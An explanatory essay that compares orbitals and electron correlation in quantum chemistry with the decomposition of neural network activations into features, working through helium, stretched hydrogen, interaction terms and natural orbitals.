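# Electron orbitals and neural network features: does interpreting a network part by part require parts that do not interact?

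## Orbitals, features and what it means for parts to be separable

An orbital is a mathematical function that describes one electron in an atom or molecule. Chemists combine orbitals to describe the state of many electrons, and much of the everyday language of chemistry (shells, lone pairs, bonds) refers to them. A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, similarly describe a network's internal state as a combination of features and try to explain its behaviour in terms of those features.

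Electrons repel each other, so giving each electron its own orbital is an approximation, which chemists then correct. The question is whether describing a network by its features relies on a similar approximation and, if so, what it leaves out. The comparison is informal, and nobody appears to have worked it out in full. *Renormalization Redux*, an essay on applying methods from quantum field theory to interpretability, describes a related case, a limit of very wide networks in which the neurons stop interacting and behave like independent particles. The independent parts in this limit are neurons, however, and the features that researchers look for usually span many of them.

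### Electrons one at a time

The state of all the electrons in an atom is a single function, the wavefunction Ψ. It takes the positions and spins of all the electrons and returns a number whose squared magnitude gives the probability of that arrangement. A state of definite energy solves the Schrödinger equation, HΨ = EΨ, where H, the Hamiltonian, is the operator for total energy and E is the energy of the state. Such a Ψ is an eigenvector of H, meaning that H only multiplies it by a number. As the primer *Introduction to Quantum Chemistry and DFT* explains, this one function determines every property of the system. But for ten electrons, Ψ depends on 30 position coordinates, and a table with ten values per coordinate would have 10³⁰ entries.

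If electrons did not interact, a many-electron problem would separate into one-electron problems. For two electrons, the Hamiltonian would be a sum, h(1) + h(2), where h(1) covers the motion of electron 1 and its attraction to the nucleus and h(2) does the same for electron 2. If φₐ and φ_b are solutions of the one-electron problem with energies εₐ and ε_b, their product φₐ(1)φ_b(2) would solve the two-electron problem exactly, with energy εₐ + ε_b.

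Repulsion adds a term 1/r₁₂ (in suitable units) to the Hamiltonian, where r₁₂ is the distance between the two electrons. Applying the Hamiltonian to the product now multiplies it by εₐ + ε_b + 1/r₁₂. This factor varies with the electrons' positions, so the product no longer solves the equation. No other choice of one-electron functions works either, because 1/r₁₂ would have to be the sum of a function of electron 1 alone and a function of electron 2 alone, and it is not.

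Even if electrons did not repel each other, a plain product of orbitals could not describe them, because their wavefunction must change sign when any two of them trade places. The simplest function built from orbitals that obeys this rule is the Slater determinant, which for two electrons is [φₐ(1)φ_b(2) − φ_b(1)φₐ(2)]/√2. It vanishes when φₐ and φ_b are the same, so two electrons cannot share a state.

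The usual orbital methods do include repulsion between electrons, on average. In the Hartree–Fock method, the standard starting point, each electron moves in the field of a smooth cloud of charge that represents all the others. The cloud and the orbitals depend on each other, so the calculation starts with guessed orbitals, computes the field, solves for new orbitals, and repeats until nothing changes. Physicists use the term "mean field" for any approximation in which each part responds to the average effect of the others. Even in this approximation, the total energy is not the sum of the orbital energies, because that sum would count the repulsion between each pair of electrons twice.

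A mean field leaves out how one electron moves aside when another comes near. The correlation energy is the difference between the exact energy and the best energy a single determinant can give. It is small compared with the total energy of most atoms but large enough to matter for chemistry.

Chemists have several ways to recover the correlation that a single determinant leaves out. Many of these methods use a mixture of determinants. In *Natural-Orbital-Based Neural Network Configuration Interaction*, Thirion, Schmerwitz and colleagues (2025) work with methods that keep only the most relevant determinants, which a neural network helps to select. They note that the orbitals in such calculations typically come from Hartree–Fock and so are optimal only at the mean-field level. They instead compute new orbitals from an intermediate state that already contains some correlation, so the choice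 of orbitals can itself take the interactions into account.

Another approach changes the orbital. *Is attention all you need to solve the correlated electron problem?* (2025) replaces φᵢ(rᵢ), a function of one electron's position, with a function that also takes the positions of all the other electrons. The idea comes from studies of superfluid helium, and the paper implements it with self-attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different words. The new function is still called an orbital, though it no longer describes one electron by itself.

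### Features in a neural network

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, with one number for each neuron. We can treat this list as a vector **a** in a space with one dimension per neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned from single neurons to directions in this space.

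*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard picture, in which each feature has a direction. When several features are present, the activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words. The vector for "king", minus that for "man", plus that for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues caution that only the step from features to activations is linear, and that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

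A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. In a small experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when each feature was rarely present. They call this superposition, but it is unrelated to superposition in quantum mechanics.

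When feature directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up some of the others. Suppose five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Reading one feature then picks up 0.31 of each neighbour's strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). If one neighbour is present with strength 1, the network can remove the stray signal by subtracting 0.31 and setting any negative result to zero. If both neighbours are present at that strength, the stray signal is 0.62, and the same subtraction leaves half of it. This kind of storage works as long as features rarely occur together.

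To find the directions in a real network, researchers most often train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

**a** ≈ Σ cᵢ**f**ᵢ

Here **f**ᵢ is the direction of feature i and cᵢ is its strength on the input at hand, which is zero for most features. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the training as a pursuit of two aims: to reconstruct the activations and to keep few dictionary entries active. A common form of the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

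‖**a** − Σ cᵢ**f**ᵢ‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|

where the directions have fixed length and λ sets the price of using more features. Note what is missing from this formula. It contains no reward for features whose effects on the output add up, and none for features that occur independently of each other. Sharkey and colleagues list a related limitation, that the method decomposes activations and leaves the mechanisms acting on them undescribed. How well such dictionaries do in practice is a separate and contested matter.

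The word "feature" has no settled definition. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, considers several, including a meaningful property that the network encodes as a direction, and whatever "independent units" a representation breaks down into. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers use the word both for a property of the input and for whatever represents that property inside the network. Below, "feature" means the property and "feature direction" means the vector that represents it.

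Olah argues that a network's activations have too many possible values to understand case by case, so one must break them into pieces that a person can understand independently. The comparison with orbitals raises the question of how independent those pieces must be. On a strong reading, features are valid only if they do not interact, just as one-electron solutions are exact only if electrons do not repel each other. On a weaker reading, features are useful, but one must add their interactions back, as chemists do with electron correlation. Chemical practice fits the weaker reading, since chemists use orbitals every day for electrons that interact. This does not settle the matter for networks, where nobody has an equation like Schrödinger's to check the answer against.

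### Three meanings of separable

Both forms of the question depend on what "do not interact" means, and for features it can mean at least three things. Features are separable in representation if the activations are a sum of feature vectors, one for each feature present, plus perhaps a fixed vector. Two features are separable in their effects if their combined change to the output equals the sum of the changes each makes alone. They are separable in statistics if the presence of one does not change the probability that the other is present.

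None of these implies another. The three small networks below are made-up examples that illustrate this. Each has two features, A and B, which are either absent (0) or present (1).

| Activations | Output | How A and B occur | Separable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for A, one for B | 1 if both are present, otherwise 0 | Usually together | Representation only |
| One neuron for each of the four combinations | A + B | Usually together | Effects only |
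| One neuron for each of the four combinations | 1 if exactly one is present, otherwise 0 | As two independent fair coins | Statistics only |

In the top row, the activations are (A, B), an exact sum of feature vectors, but neither feature affects the output without the other. A dictionary can therefore capture every feature direction perfectly even when the effects consist entirely of interaction. In the middle row, "both" has its own neuron, so its vector is not the sum of the vectors for A and for B, but weights of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four neurons make the effects add exactly. Changing those weights to 0, 1, 1 and 0 gives the bottom row, where the inputs are independent but their effects do not add.

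However, the four-neuron code is linear if the four combinations, instead of A and B, count as the features. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

Chemistry has an example of the same mismatch. If electrons did not repel each other, their energies would add exactly, but their positions would still not be independent, because the Slater determinant is zero wherever two electrons of the same spin are at the same point.

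### Measuring an interaction

For effects on the output there is a standard measure. Let v be any number of interest, such as the score a network gives to an answer. Measure it with both parts in place, with each alone and with neither, which in practice means ablation, the removal or replacement of parts of the network. The interaction term is

I = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

*A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (Jansma, 2024) explains the formula with two genetic variants, A and B, and a person's height. Suppose people with neither variant are 170 cm tall on average, people with only A are 173, people with only B are 172, and people with both are 180 (the numbers are invented). Adding the separate effects of 3 and 2 cm to 170 predicts 175 cm for people with both, so I is the remaining 5 cm. I is also the difference between the 8 cm that A adds in people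 who have B and the 3 cm it adds in people who do not.

The value of I depends on the scale of v. If A doubles a quantity and B triples it, the four measurements might be 1, 2, 3 and 6, which makes I equal to 2. If v is the logarithm of that quantity instead, I is zero. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether two features interact, without either being wrong, because one measures the network's output as a probability and the other as the logarithm of a probability.

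The same subtraction also works for the other two meanings of separable. For the activation vectors of the four-neuron code, it gives (1, −1, −1, 1), whereas it would give zero if the code were a sum of feature vectors. For statistical independence, Jansma applies the subtraction to entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Subtracting two variables' separate entropies from their joint entropy gives the negative of their mutual information, which is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

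With three parts, pairs no longer suffice, and the three-way term is

v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none)

The pattern continues for any number of parts, with the sign alternating as parts drop out. Any v then equals a constant plus a term for each part, each pair, and so on, up to one term for all the parts together. Jansma shows that these terms are unique once we choose the parts and take all their subsets, and that geneticists, game theorists and machine learning researchers have all used this expansion under different names.

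Two logical functions show how much a description by single parts can capture. AND is 1 when both inputs are true. XOR is 1 when exactly one is. Write each input as +1 for true and −1 for false, and let all four combinations be equally likely. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove that every function of such inputs has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of products of inputs, and that its variance is the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the constant. For the two functions this gives

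AND = ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂

XOR = ½ − ½x₁x₂

Besides the constant, AND has three terms with equal weights. Two of them depend on a single input, so single-input terms explain two thirds of AND's variance. They explain none of XOR's, so someone who studied the inputs of XOR one at a time, averaging over the other, would conclude that neither had any effect.

The figure of two thirds depends on the baseline. Measured from "none", AND is all interaction, because v(A), v(B) and v(none) are all zero and v(AB) is 1, so I is 1. Both accounts are right. Turning on A does nothing when B is off and changes the output by 1 when B is on. The average effect is ½, which O'Donnell and Tan's expansion attributes to A alone. The share of a network's behaviour that "single features" explain can therefore depend on the state in which the experimenter leaves the other features. A mean field does something similar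 when it includes the average repulsion from the other electrons in each orbital and counts only departures from that average as correlation. The likeness is loose, since Hartree–Fock also readjusts the orbitals to one another.

Tests of pairs can also miss an interaction among three parts. O'Donnell and Tan expand the majority vote of three inputs as ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. Three quarters of the variance comes from single inputs, a quarter from the three together, and none from any pair.

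Giving each part a single score can hide all this. The Shapley value, which machine learning researchers borrowed from game theory, splits each interaction equally among the parts involved. For AND, measured from "none", it gives A and B one half each. The sum ½A + ½B, which has no interaction, gets the same scores. So contributions that add up to the right total are not evidence that the effects themselves add.

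Computing every term is rarely feasible. Twenty parts have 190 pairs and 1,048,576 terms in all, counting the constant. A dictionary of 16 million features, the size Sharkey and colleagues report for one trained on GPT-4, has about 128 trillion pairs. Anyone adding interactions back has to cut off the expansion at some point and hope that the remaining terms are small, which they sometimes are. Jansma cites work on cyclobutanes, small ring-shaped molecules, in which chemists added methyl groups one by one and found that the higher terms shrank, so the shortened expansion was a good approximation.

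In *Towards Interpretability of Neural Quantum States*, Döschl and Bohrdt (2025) found a case where high-order interactions remain important even though the parts are separable in an obvious sense. They studied a grid of 16 spins, each up or down, whose lowest-energy state is an antiferromagnet, in which neighbours point opposite ways, like the colours on a chessboard. This is a product state, so stating the direction of each spin specifies it completely. They then trained a network that writes the wavefunction as a sum of products of spins, and limited how many spins each product could include. With products of up to 8 spins, the energy was still off by about 10%. With products of up to 11, which make up 96% of all the terms, the error was around 1%. It fell to about 0.1% only when products of every size up to 16 were included.

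This is because a single chessboard pattern is a large AND of conditions on all 16 spins (spin 1 is up, spin 2 is down, and so on). Its wavefunction is nonzero for only one of 65,536 arrangements, and all 65,536 terms in its expansion have the same size. Single-spin terms are 16 of the 65,535 non-constant terms, so they account for about 0.02% of the variance. A function that is separable as a product can therefore be about as far as possible from being separable as a sum.

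The number of interaction terms depends partly on how the system is described. Döschl and Bohrdt also show that the expansion is equivalent to looking at the same spins along a different axis. The chessboard state therefore needs one term instead of 65,536 if it is written from the start in terms of spins along that other axis, though that term is a product of eight spins. Jansma concludes more generally that different ways of dividing a system into parts give different interactions, all equally valid as accounts of the whole. Williams and colleagues, drawing on the philosophy of science, similarly doubt that a neural network has one true decomposition. They would judge a proposed decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. On that view, strong interactions between a network's features may mean that the researcher has picked the wrong features, and a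 different dictionary might have fewer interactions. The mathematics does not guarantee that such a dictionary exists, or that its entries would mean anything to a person.

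## Helium and stretched hydrogen: what a one-electron description leaves out

Helium has two electrons, which makes it the smallest atom in which electrons repel each other. Physicists know its ground-state energy, the lowest energy it can have, to 35 digits, so one can see exactly how much a description by orbitals misses. With the nucleus held still, the Hamiltonian is

H = −½∇₁² − ½∇₂² − 2/r₁ − 2/r₂ + 1/r₁₂

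The first two terms are the electrons' kinetic energies. The next two are their attraction to the nucleus, which has charge 2, and the last is the repulsion between them. Distances are in bohrs (about 0.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres) and energies in hartrees. One hartree is 27.2 electronvolts, or 627.5 kilocalories per mole. Zero energy means that both electrons are far from the nucleus and from each other.

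Nobody has a closed formula for helium's exact energy. But in 1929 Egil Hylleraas wrote the wavefunction as a series in three distances, including the distance between the electrons. With enough terms, this series gives the energy to any desired accuracy. Li, Drummond and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing many-body approaches against the helium atom exact solution*, use the result, −2.9037 hartrees, to test approximate methods.

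### From no repulsion to averaged repulsion

Without the repulsion term, each electron interacts only with the nucleus. Its lowest orbital is proportional to e^(−2r), where r is the distance from the nucleus, and has an energy of −2 hartrees. Two such electrons have a total energy of −4.000 hartrees, which is too low by 1.1 hartrees, or about 30 electronvolts.

The simplest correction keeps these orbitals and adds the average repulsion between two clouds of charge with this shape. For two electrons in an orbital proportional to e^(−ζr), this repulsion is 5ζ/8. With ζ = 2 it is 1.25, so the energy becomes −2.750.

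This is now too high, as it has to be. The average energy of any trial wavefunction is at or above the exact ground-state energy, so one can vary the trial function and keep whichever version gives the lowest energy. Suppose ζ can vary. Each electron then has kinetic energy ζ²/2 and attraction −2ζ, and the total is

E(ζ) = ζ² − 4ζ + (5/8)ζ = ζ² − (27/8)ζ

The energy is lowest at ζ = 27/16, where it is −(27/16)² = −2.848. A single electron would have this same orbital around a nucleus of charge 27/16, so each electron in effect screens 5/16 of a unit of nuclear charge from the other.

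The Hartree–Fock method also drops the requirement that the orbital be an exponential, and finds the best orbital of any shape.

| Treatment of the repulsion | Energy (hartrees) | Difference from exact |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | −4.000 | −1.096 |
| Averaged over the unchanged orbitals | −2.750 | +0.154 |
| Averaged, with orbitals for a nuclear charge of 27/16 | −2.848 | +0.056 |
| Averaged, with the best orbital (Hartree–Fock) | −2.862 | +0.042 |
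| Exact | −2.904 | 0 |

### The self-consistent loop

In the Hartree–Fock description of helium, both electrons occupy the same orbital φ, with opposite spins. This orbital satisfies

[−½∇² − 2/r + V(r)] φ = εφ

where V(r) is the repulsion from the other electron's cloud and ε is the orbital energy. Because V depends on φ, the calculation runs in a loop:

1. Guess φ, for example the exponential with ζ = 27/16.
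2. Square φ to get the charge cloud of one electron.
3. Compute the repulsion from that cloud. For the exponential it is V(r) = [1 − (1 + ζr)e^(−2ζr)]/r.
4. Solve the equation with this V for a new φ and ε.
5. If the new φ differs from the old one, return to step 2 with the new one.

The formula in step 3 shows why the exponential is not good enough. Close to the nucleus, V levels off at ζ, which is much smaller in magnitude than the attraction −2/r. Far away, V is close to 1/r, which cancels half of the attraction and leaves the attraction of a nucleus of charge 1. No single ζ suits both regions, so the first pass already changes the shape of the orbital.

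Programs write the orbital as a sum of standard functions and adjust the coefficients. Baskerville, King and Cox (2019), in *Electron correlation in Li+, He, H− and the critical nuclear charge system*, use 20 terms for the Hartree–Fock orbital of helium and 4,389 for a nearly exact wavefunction. The loop does not always converge, and a common remedy is to mix each new orbital with the previous one.

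The field in the loop must come from the other electron only. Li and colleagues also list the energy when each electron moves in the field of both clouds, including its own. It is −1.95 hartrees, almost one hartree too high. Hartree–Fock removes this self-repulsion through a term called exchange, which follows from the rule that the wavefunction changes sign when two electrons trade places.

### Orbital energies do not add up to the total

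Let h be the kinetic energy and nuclear attraction of one electron in φ, and let J be the average repulsion between the two electrons. The orbital energy includes the full repulsion from the other electron, so ε = h + J. The sum of the two orbital energies counts J twice, so the total is

E = 2h + J = 2ε − J

Baskerville and colleagues report values of −2.8617 for E and 1.0258 for J, which make ε equal to −0.9180. The two orbital energies therefore add up to −1.836, more than a hartree above the Hartree–Fock energy. The electrons' contributions to the energy are not additive, even though the method treats each electron as if it moved alone in a smooth field.

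One can also measure the interaction by removing electrons, as in the formula for I. If v is the energy of the atom with both electrons, with either one, or with neither, then I = −2.904 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 1.096 hartrees. Using the Hartree–Fock energy in place of the exact one gives 1.138, about 4% too large. Hartree–Fock therefore includes nearly all of the interaction's effect on the energy, by treating the interaction as an average.

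The value of I changes if the remaining electron has to keep its old orbital when the other one is removed. Its energy is then h, or −1.944, instead of −2, and I equals J, or 1.026. The energies differ because the remaining electron's cloud would otherwise contract towards the nucleus. So even with two electrons, the size of an interaction depends on whether the rest of the system can readjust after a removal.

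### The energy that remains

The correlation energy of helium is the remaining 0.0420 hartrees, which is 1.14 electronvolts or 26.4 kilocalories per mole. This is only 1.4% of the total energy, but chemistry depends on much smaller differences. A hydrogen bond between two water molecules has an energy of about 5 kilocalories per mole. At room temperature, an error of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of ten. Li and colleagues give the usual standard for chemical accuracy as 1 kilocalorie per mole.

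For the nitrogen molecule, Schmerwitz, Thirion and colleagues (2024), in *A Neural-Network-Based Selective Configuration Interaction Approach to Molecular Electronic Structure*, compute a correlation energy of 0.349 hartrees. That is almost as large as the measured energy needed to pull the two atoms apart, 0.364 hartrees, and their bond is one of the strongest in chemistry. But separate nitrogen atoms have correlation energy too, and only the change in it affects the strength of the bond. Chemists can often rely on the errors from leaving out correlation energy to partly cancel, but they cancel poorly when a bond breaks.

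In helium, the error of Hartree–Fock is very unevenly spread over the properties of the atom. Baskerville and colleagues compare several of them:

| Property of helium | Hartree–Fock | Nearly exact |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of an electron from the nucleus (bohrs) | 0.927 | 0.929 |
| Average distance between the electrons (bohrs) | 1.362 | 1.422 |
| Probability density for both electrons at the same point | 0.191 | 0.106 |

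The Hartree–Fock description of helium gets an electron's average distance from the nucleus right to within 0.3%, but its probability density for finding the two electrons at the same point is 79% too high. Someone who checked only single-electron properties would miss this error.

The cause is the form of the Hartree–Fock wavefunction. For helium, the spin part provides the sign change required when the electrons are swapped, so the part that depends on position is φ(r₁)φ(r₂). The two positions are then statistically independent, and finding one electron on the left of the nucleus does not make the other more likely to be on the right. In the true state, each electron is surrounded by a Coulomb hole, a region where the other electron is less likely to be than Hartree–Fock predicts. In helium the hole extends to 1.07 bohrs and removes about 4.6% of the total probability from that range of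 distances. Correlation also makes separations beyond 3.6 bohrs slightly less likely, which produces a second, much shallower hole.

Hartree–Fock helium is thus separable in statistics but not in effects, the reverse of the earlier example of same-spin electrons without repulsion.

A small correlation energy can also determine whether an ion is stable. The hydride ion has two electrons, like helium, but its nucleus has charge 1. Its correlation energy is 0.040 hartrees, almost the same as helium's, but its total energy is much smaller in magnitude. Hartree–Fock gives a total of −0.488 hartrees, which is higher than the −0.500 of a hydrogen atom with the other electron far away, so it predicts that the ion would lose an electron. The exact energy is −0.528 hartrees, so the ion is stable.

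Density functional theory offers a way to get the exact energy from a single determinant. It replaces the real electrons with imaginary ones that do not repel each other, and chooses the potential they move in so that their total density matches that of the real electrons. A separate formula then gives the energy from this density. For helium, physicists have worked backwards from the exact solution to find the required potential, and it reproduces −2.9037. Li and colleagues stress that this cannot predict anything new, since one must know the answer first. Two widely used approximate formulas give −2.835 and −2.893. Still, the example shows that a description using parts that do not interact can match the density and total energy of a system whose parts do. The potential and the energy formula account for the interaction, but the determinant still gives the wrong probabilities for pairs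 of electrons.

### Pulling a hydrogen molecule apart

In helium the single determinant is a good starting point. In a hydrogen molecule it becomes a bad one as the atoms move apart. Graves, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2023), in *The Electronic Structure of the Hydrogen Molecule*, work through this case in a minimal basis, meaning one orbital per atom. Call these orbitals L for the left atom and R for the right. When the atoms are far apart, L and R hardly overlap, and symmetry allows just two combinations of them:

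φ₊ = (L + R)/√2 and φ₋ = (L − R)/√2

The bonding orbital φ₊ has the lower energy, so Hartree–Fock puts both electrons there with opposite spins. Multiplying out the part that depends on position gives

φ₊(1)φ₊(2) = ½[L(1)R(2) + R(1)L(2)] + ½[L(1)L(2) + R(1)R(2)]

In the first bracket, each atom has one electron. In the second, which chemists call ionic, one atom has both electrons and the other is a bare proton. The two brackets have equal weight, so this description gives a 50% chance of finding a pair of ions, however far apart the atoms are. Real hydrogen molecules separate into two neutral atoms, so the chance should be zero when the atoms are far apart.

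Two electrons in the same hydrogen orbital repel each other with an average energy of 5/8 hartree (the earlier formula with ζ = 1). Here they share an atom half of the time, so the error in the energy is about 0.31 hartree. Graves and colleagues approximate each orbital by a single bell curve and find 0.30. Both figures are nearly twice the energy of the real bond, about 0.17 hartree. Graves and colleagues note that researchers call this failure the "dissociation catastrophe".

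The repair uses a second determinant, with both electrons in the antibonding orbital φ₋:

φ₋(1)φ₋(2) = −½[L(1)R(2) + R(1)L(2)] + ½[L(1)L(2) + R(1)R(2)]

The ionic bracket is the same as before, while the other one has changed sign. Subtracting this determinant from the first cancels the ionic terms:

[φ₊(1)φ₊(2) − φ₋(1)φ₋(2)]/√2 = [L(1)R(2) + R(1)L(2)]/√2

The remaining terms describe exactly two neutral atoms. Near the normal bond length, the best mixture is almost entirely the first determinant, so Hartree–Fock works well there.

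The electrons in the separated atoms exert almost no force on each other, but if one is on the left, the other is on the right. The mutual information between their positions (left or right) is one bit, the largest possible value, whereas in the Hartree–Fock state it is zero. So even when two parts do not currently influence each other, it may not be possible to describe them independently.

Letting the two electrons have different orbitals partly corrects the single determinant. The spin-up electron can then be on the left atom and the spin-down electron on the right. In the minimal basis, this lowers the energy once the atoms are more than 2.47 bohrs apart, and at large distance it gives the correct energy. But the true ground state has a total spin of zero, and either spin is equally likely to be on either atom. The new determinant gets the energy right by assigning each spin to a particular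 atom, and it is an even mixture of a state with total spin zero and one with total spin one.

### Orbitals as a basis

Mixing determinants is a general method, called configuration interaction. A configuration is an assignment of electrons to orbitals, and each one has a determinant Φ. One writes the state as

Ψ = C₀Φ₀ + C₁Φ₁ + C₂Φ₂ + …

computes the matrix of the Hamiltonian between every pair of determinants, and finds its lowest eigenvalue, which is the energy. The eigenvector gives the coefficients C. For the separated hydrogen atoms the matrix has only two rows. Measured from the energy of two neutral atoms, in the basis that Graves and colleagues use, both diagonal entries are 0.30 and so are both off-diagonal ones. The eigenvalues are 0, for two neutral atoms, and 0.60, for a pair of ions.

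Chemists call an expansion full configuration interaction if it contains every determinant that can be built from the chosen orbitals. Its only error comes from using a limited set of orbitals. The orbitals serve as coordinates, and the coefficients of the determinants account for all the interaction between electrons. Writing a state in terms of orbitals therefore does not assume that the electrons are independent, just as writing a curve in terms of x and y does not assume that x and y are unrelated.

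A sum of determinants can need many coefficients, one for each determinant. With 55 orbitals, helium has 55 × 55 = 3,025 determinants with one electron of each spin. Nitrogen, with 10 outer electrons in 52 orbitals, has 6.75 × 10¹². Using the 3,025 determinants for helium, Li and colleagues come within 0.0006 hartrees of the exact energy, compared with errors of 0.0035 and 0.0013 hartrees for two smaller sets of orbitals. The error shrinks slowly because the exact wavefunction has a sharp kink where the electrons meet, which sums of products of smooth one-electron functions reproduce poorly. Hylleraas's series does better because it explicitly includes the distance between the electrons.

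An obvious way to shorten the list is to keep only determinants in which at most two electrons have left their Hartree–Fock orbitals. This loses nothing for a helium atom, which has only two electrons, but it causes an error for two helium atoms very far apart. Their exact state is the product of the states of the two atoms, and each of these includes some chance that both electrons have moved to other orbitals. The product therefore includes determinants in which four electrons have moved. Without these, the calculated energy of the pair is no longer twice that of one atom, and the correlation energy recovered per atom shrinks towards zero as the number of distant atoms grows. Cutting off the sum therefore makes atoms that do not interact look as if they did. The chessboard state of 16 spins that Döschl and Bohrdt studied has a similar problem, since it is simple to write as a product but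 needs many terms as a sum. Coupled-cluster methods build the terms for four moved electrons from products of the terms for two, which is why many chemists prefer them.

### Natural orbitals

So far the orbitals have come from the mean field. One can also go the other way, start from any state of many electrons, however strongly they interact, and extract orbitals from it. For this one computes the one-body density matrix,

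γ(r, r′) = N ∫ Ψ(r, r₂, …) Ψ*(r′, r₂, …) dr₂ …

where N is the number of electrons. It averages over all electrons but one and contains whatever one can learn by examining electrons one at a time. Its eigenfunctions are the natural orbitals and its eigenvalues are their occupation numbers. If one counts both spins together, each occupation number lies between 0 and 2, and they add up to N. In a Hartree–Fock state with paired electrons, every occupation is exactly 2 or 0.

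In the minimal basis, the natural orbitals of hydrogen are φ₊ and φ₋, with occupations 2C₀² and 2C₁². These follow from the two-row matrix. If ω is the difference between its diagonal entries and K is the off-diagonal entry, the occupations are

1 ± ω/√(ω² + 4K²)

When ω is ten times K, as in a molecule that one determinant describes well, the occupations are 1.98 and 0.02. When ω is twice K, they are 1.71 and 0.29. As the bond breaks, ω goes to zero and both occupations become 1.

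Helbig, Tokatly and Rubio (2009), in *Is there a physical meaning of the natural orbitals?*, studied the same change in a model with two electrons on a line and two wells in place of atoms, which they could solve numerically without a minimal basis. With the wells close together, the occupations were nearly 2 and 0. Beyond a separation of 10 bohrs, they were indistinguishable from 1 and 1. As the occupations changed, the first natural orbital stayed close to the orbital that density functional theory gives for the same system. Helbig and colleagues conclude that methods based on natural orbitals describe breaking bonds well because the occupations can be fractional, and that the orbitals play a minor role. *Reduced density-matrix functionals applied to the Hubbard dimer* (2015) shows that in the Hubbard dimer, the simplest model of a bond between two sites, the natural orbitals are the same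 bonding and antibonding orbitals at every strength of repulsion, and only the occupations change.

Natural orbitals exist for every state, so describing a state with them does not require the electrons to be independent. The interaction shows up in how full the orbitals are. Fractional occupations also show that no choice of orbitals would turn the state into a single determinant, whereas a failed calculation with one set of orbitals could just mean that the set was wrong. If we count the two spins separately, a single determinant always has occupations of exactly 0 or 1, whichever orbitals we build it from. In the separated hydrogen atoms, all four occupations are ½.

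However, a list of natural orbitals and their occupations does not specify the state. Changing the minus sign in the repaired hydrogen state to a plus gives

[φ₊(1)φ₊(2) + φ₋(1)φ₋(2)]/√2 = [L(1)L(2) + R(1)R(2)]/√2

In this state both electrons are always on the same atom. It has the same natural orbitals and occupations as the state with one electron on each atom, but its energy is 0.60 hartrees higher. The two states differ only in the relative sign between two configurations. Helbig and colleagues cite a 1975 theorem by T. L. Gilbert that the density matrix of a ground state does determine its wavefunction. But this works only because we already know how electrons interact and that the state has the lowest energy.

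Natural orbitals are also specific to a particular state. In a single well deep enough to hold two levels, Helbig and colleagues got a good description of the first excited state by moving one electron from the ground state's first natural orbital to its second, as long as the repulsion between the electrons was weak. This failed in a shallower well with one level. The excited electron had partly escaped from the well, while all the ground-state natural orbitals that they computed stayed inside it.

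### How far a good choice shortens the expansion

For two electrons with paired spins, natural orbitals shorten the expansion as much as possible. The coefficients form a square table, with one row for each orbital of the first electron and one column for each orbital of the second. Natural orbitals make this table diagonal, so a helium calculation with 55 orbitals needs 55 determinants instead of 3,025. It still needs more than one determinant, and probably no finite number would give the exact wave function. *Compact two-electron wave function for bond dissociation and Van der Waals interactions* (2014) examines a one-dimensional hydrogen molecule and argues that none of its natural occupation numbers is exactly zero.

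With more electrons, no choice of orbitals makes the expansion this simple, but most determinants still contribute very little. The difficulty is finding the important ones without computing all of them. Schmerwitz and colleagues train a neural network to do this. Their program starts from the Hartree–Fock determinant and uses the Hamiltonian to generate a large pool of candidates. It solves the problem for a random sample of the pool and labels each sampled determinant important or unimportant based on the size of its coefficient. The network learns to predict these labels from the list of occupied orbitals, then classifies the rest of the pool. The program solves the problem again, discards the candidates that turned out to be unimportant, and repeats the cycle.

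Schmerwitz and colleagues compared their result for nitrogen with a published full calculation that used nearly 10¹⁰ determinants. They reached the same correlation energy with about 4 × 10⁵, or 25,000 times fewer. With 7 × 10⁵, they reached −0.349 hartrees, slightly lower than the full calculation's −0.346. The two calculations are not directly comparable, because the full calculation used 34 orbitals and theirs used 52 of a different kind. Much of the gain comes from this difference. A few well-chosen determinants from the larger set of orbitals gave a better energy than every determinant from the smaller set. Their expansion was also unfinished, since the energy was still falling steadily each time the number of determinants grew by a constant factor.

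That work used Hartree–Fock orbitals throughout, whereas Thirion and colleagues switched to approximate natural orbitals partway through the same kind of selection. They compared the two choices for four molecules, and the table gives the best correlation energy they found with each. Lower is better, by the same principle as for helium.

| Molecule | Hartree–Fock orbitals (hartrees) | Natural orbitals (hartrees) | Gain (kilocalories per mole) |
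|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | −0.2217 | −0.2256 | 2.4 |
| Propane | −0.2895 | −0.2954 | 3.7 |
| Water | −0.2193 | −0.2270 | 4.8 |
| Carbon monoxide | −0.2965 | −0.3122 | 9.9 |

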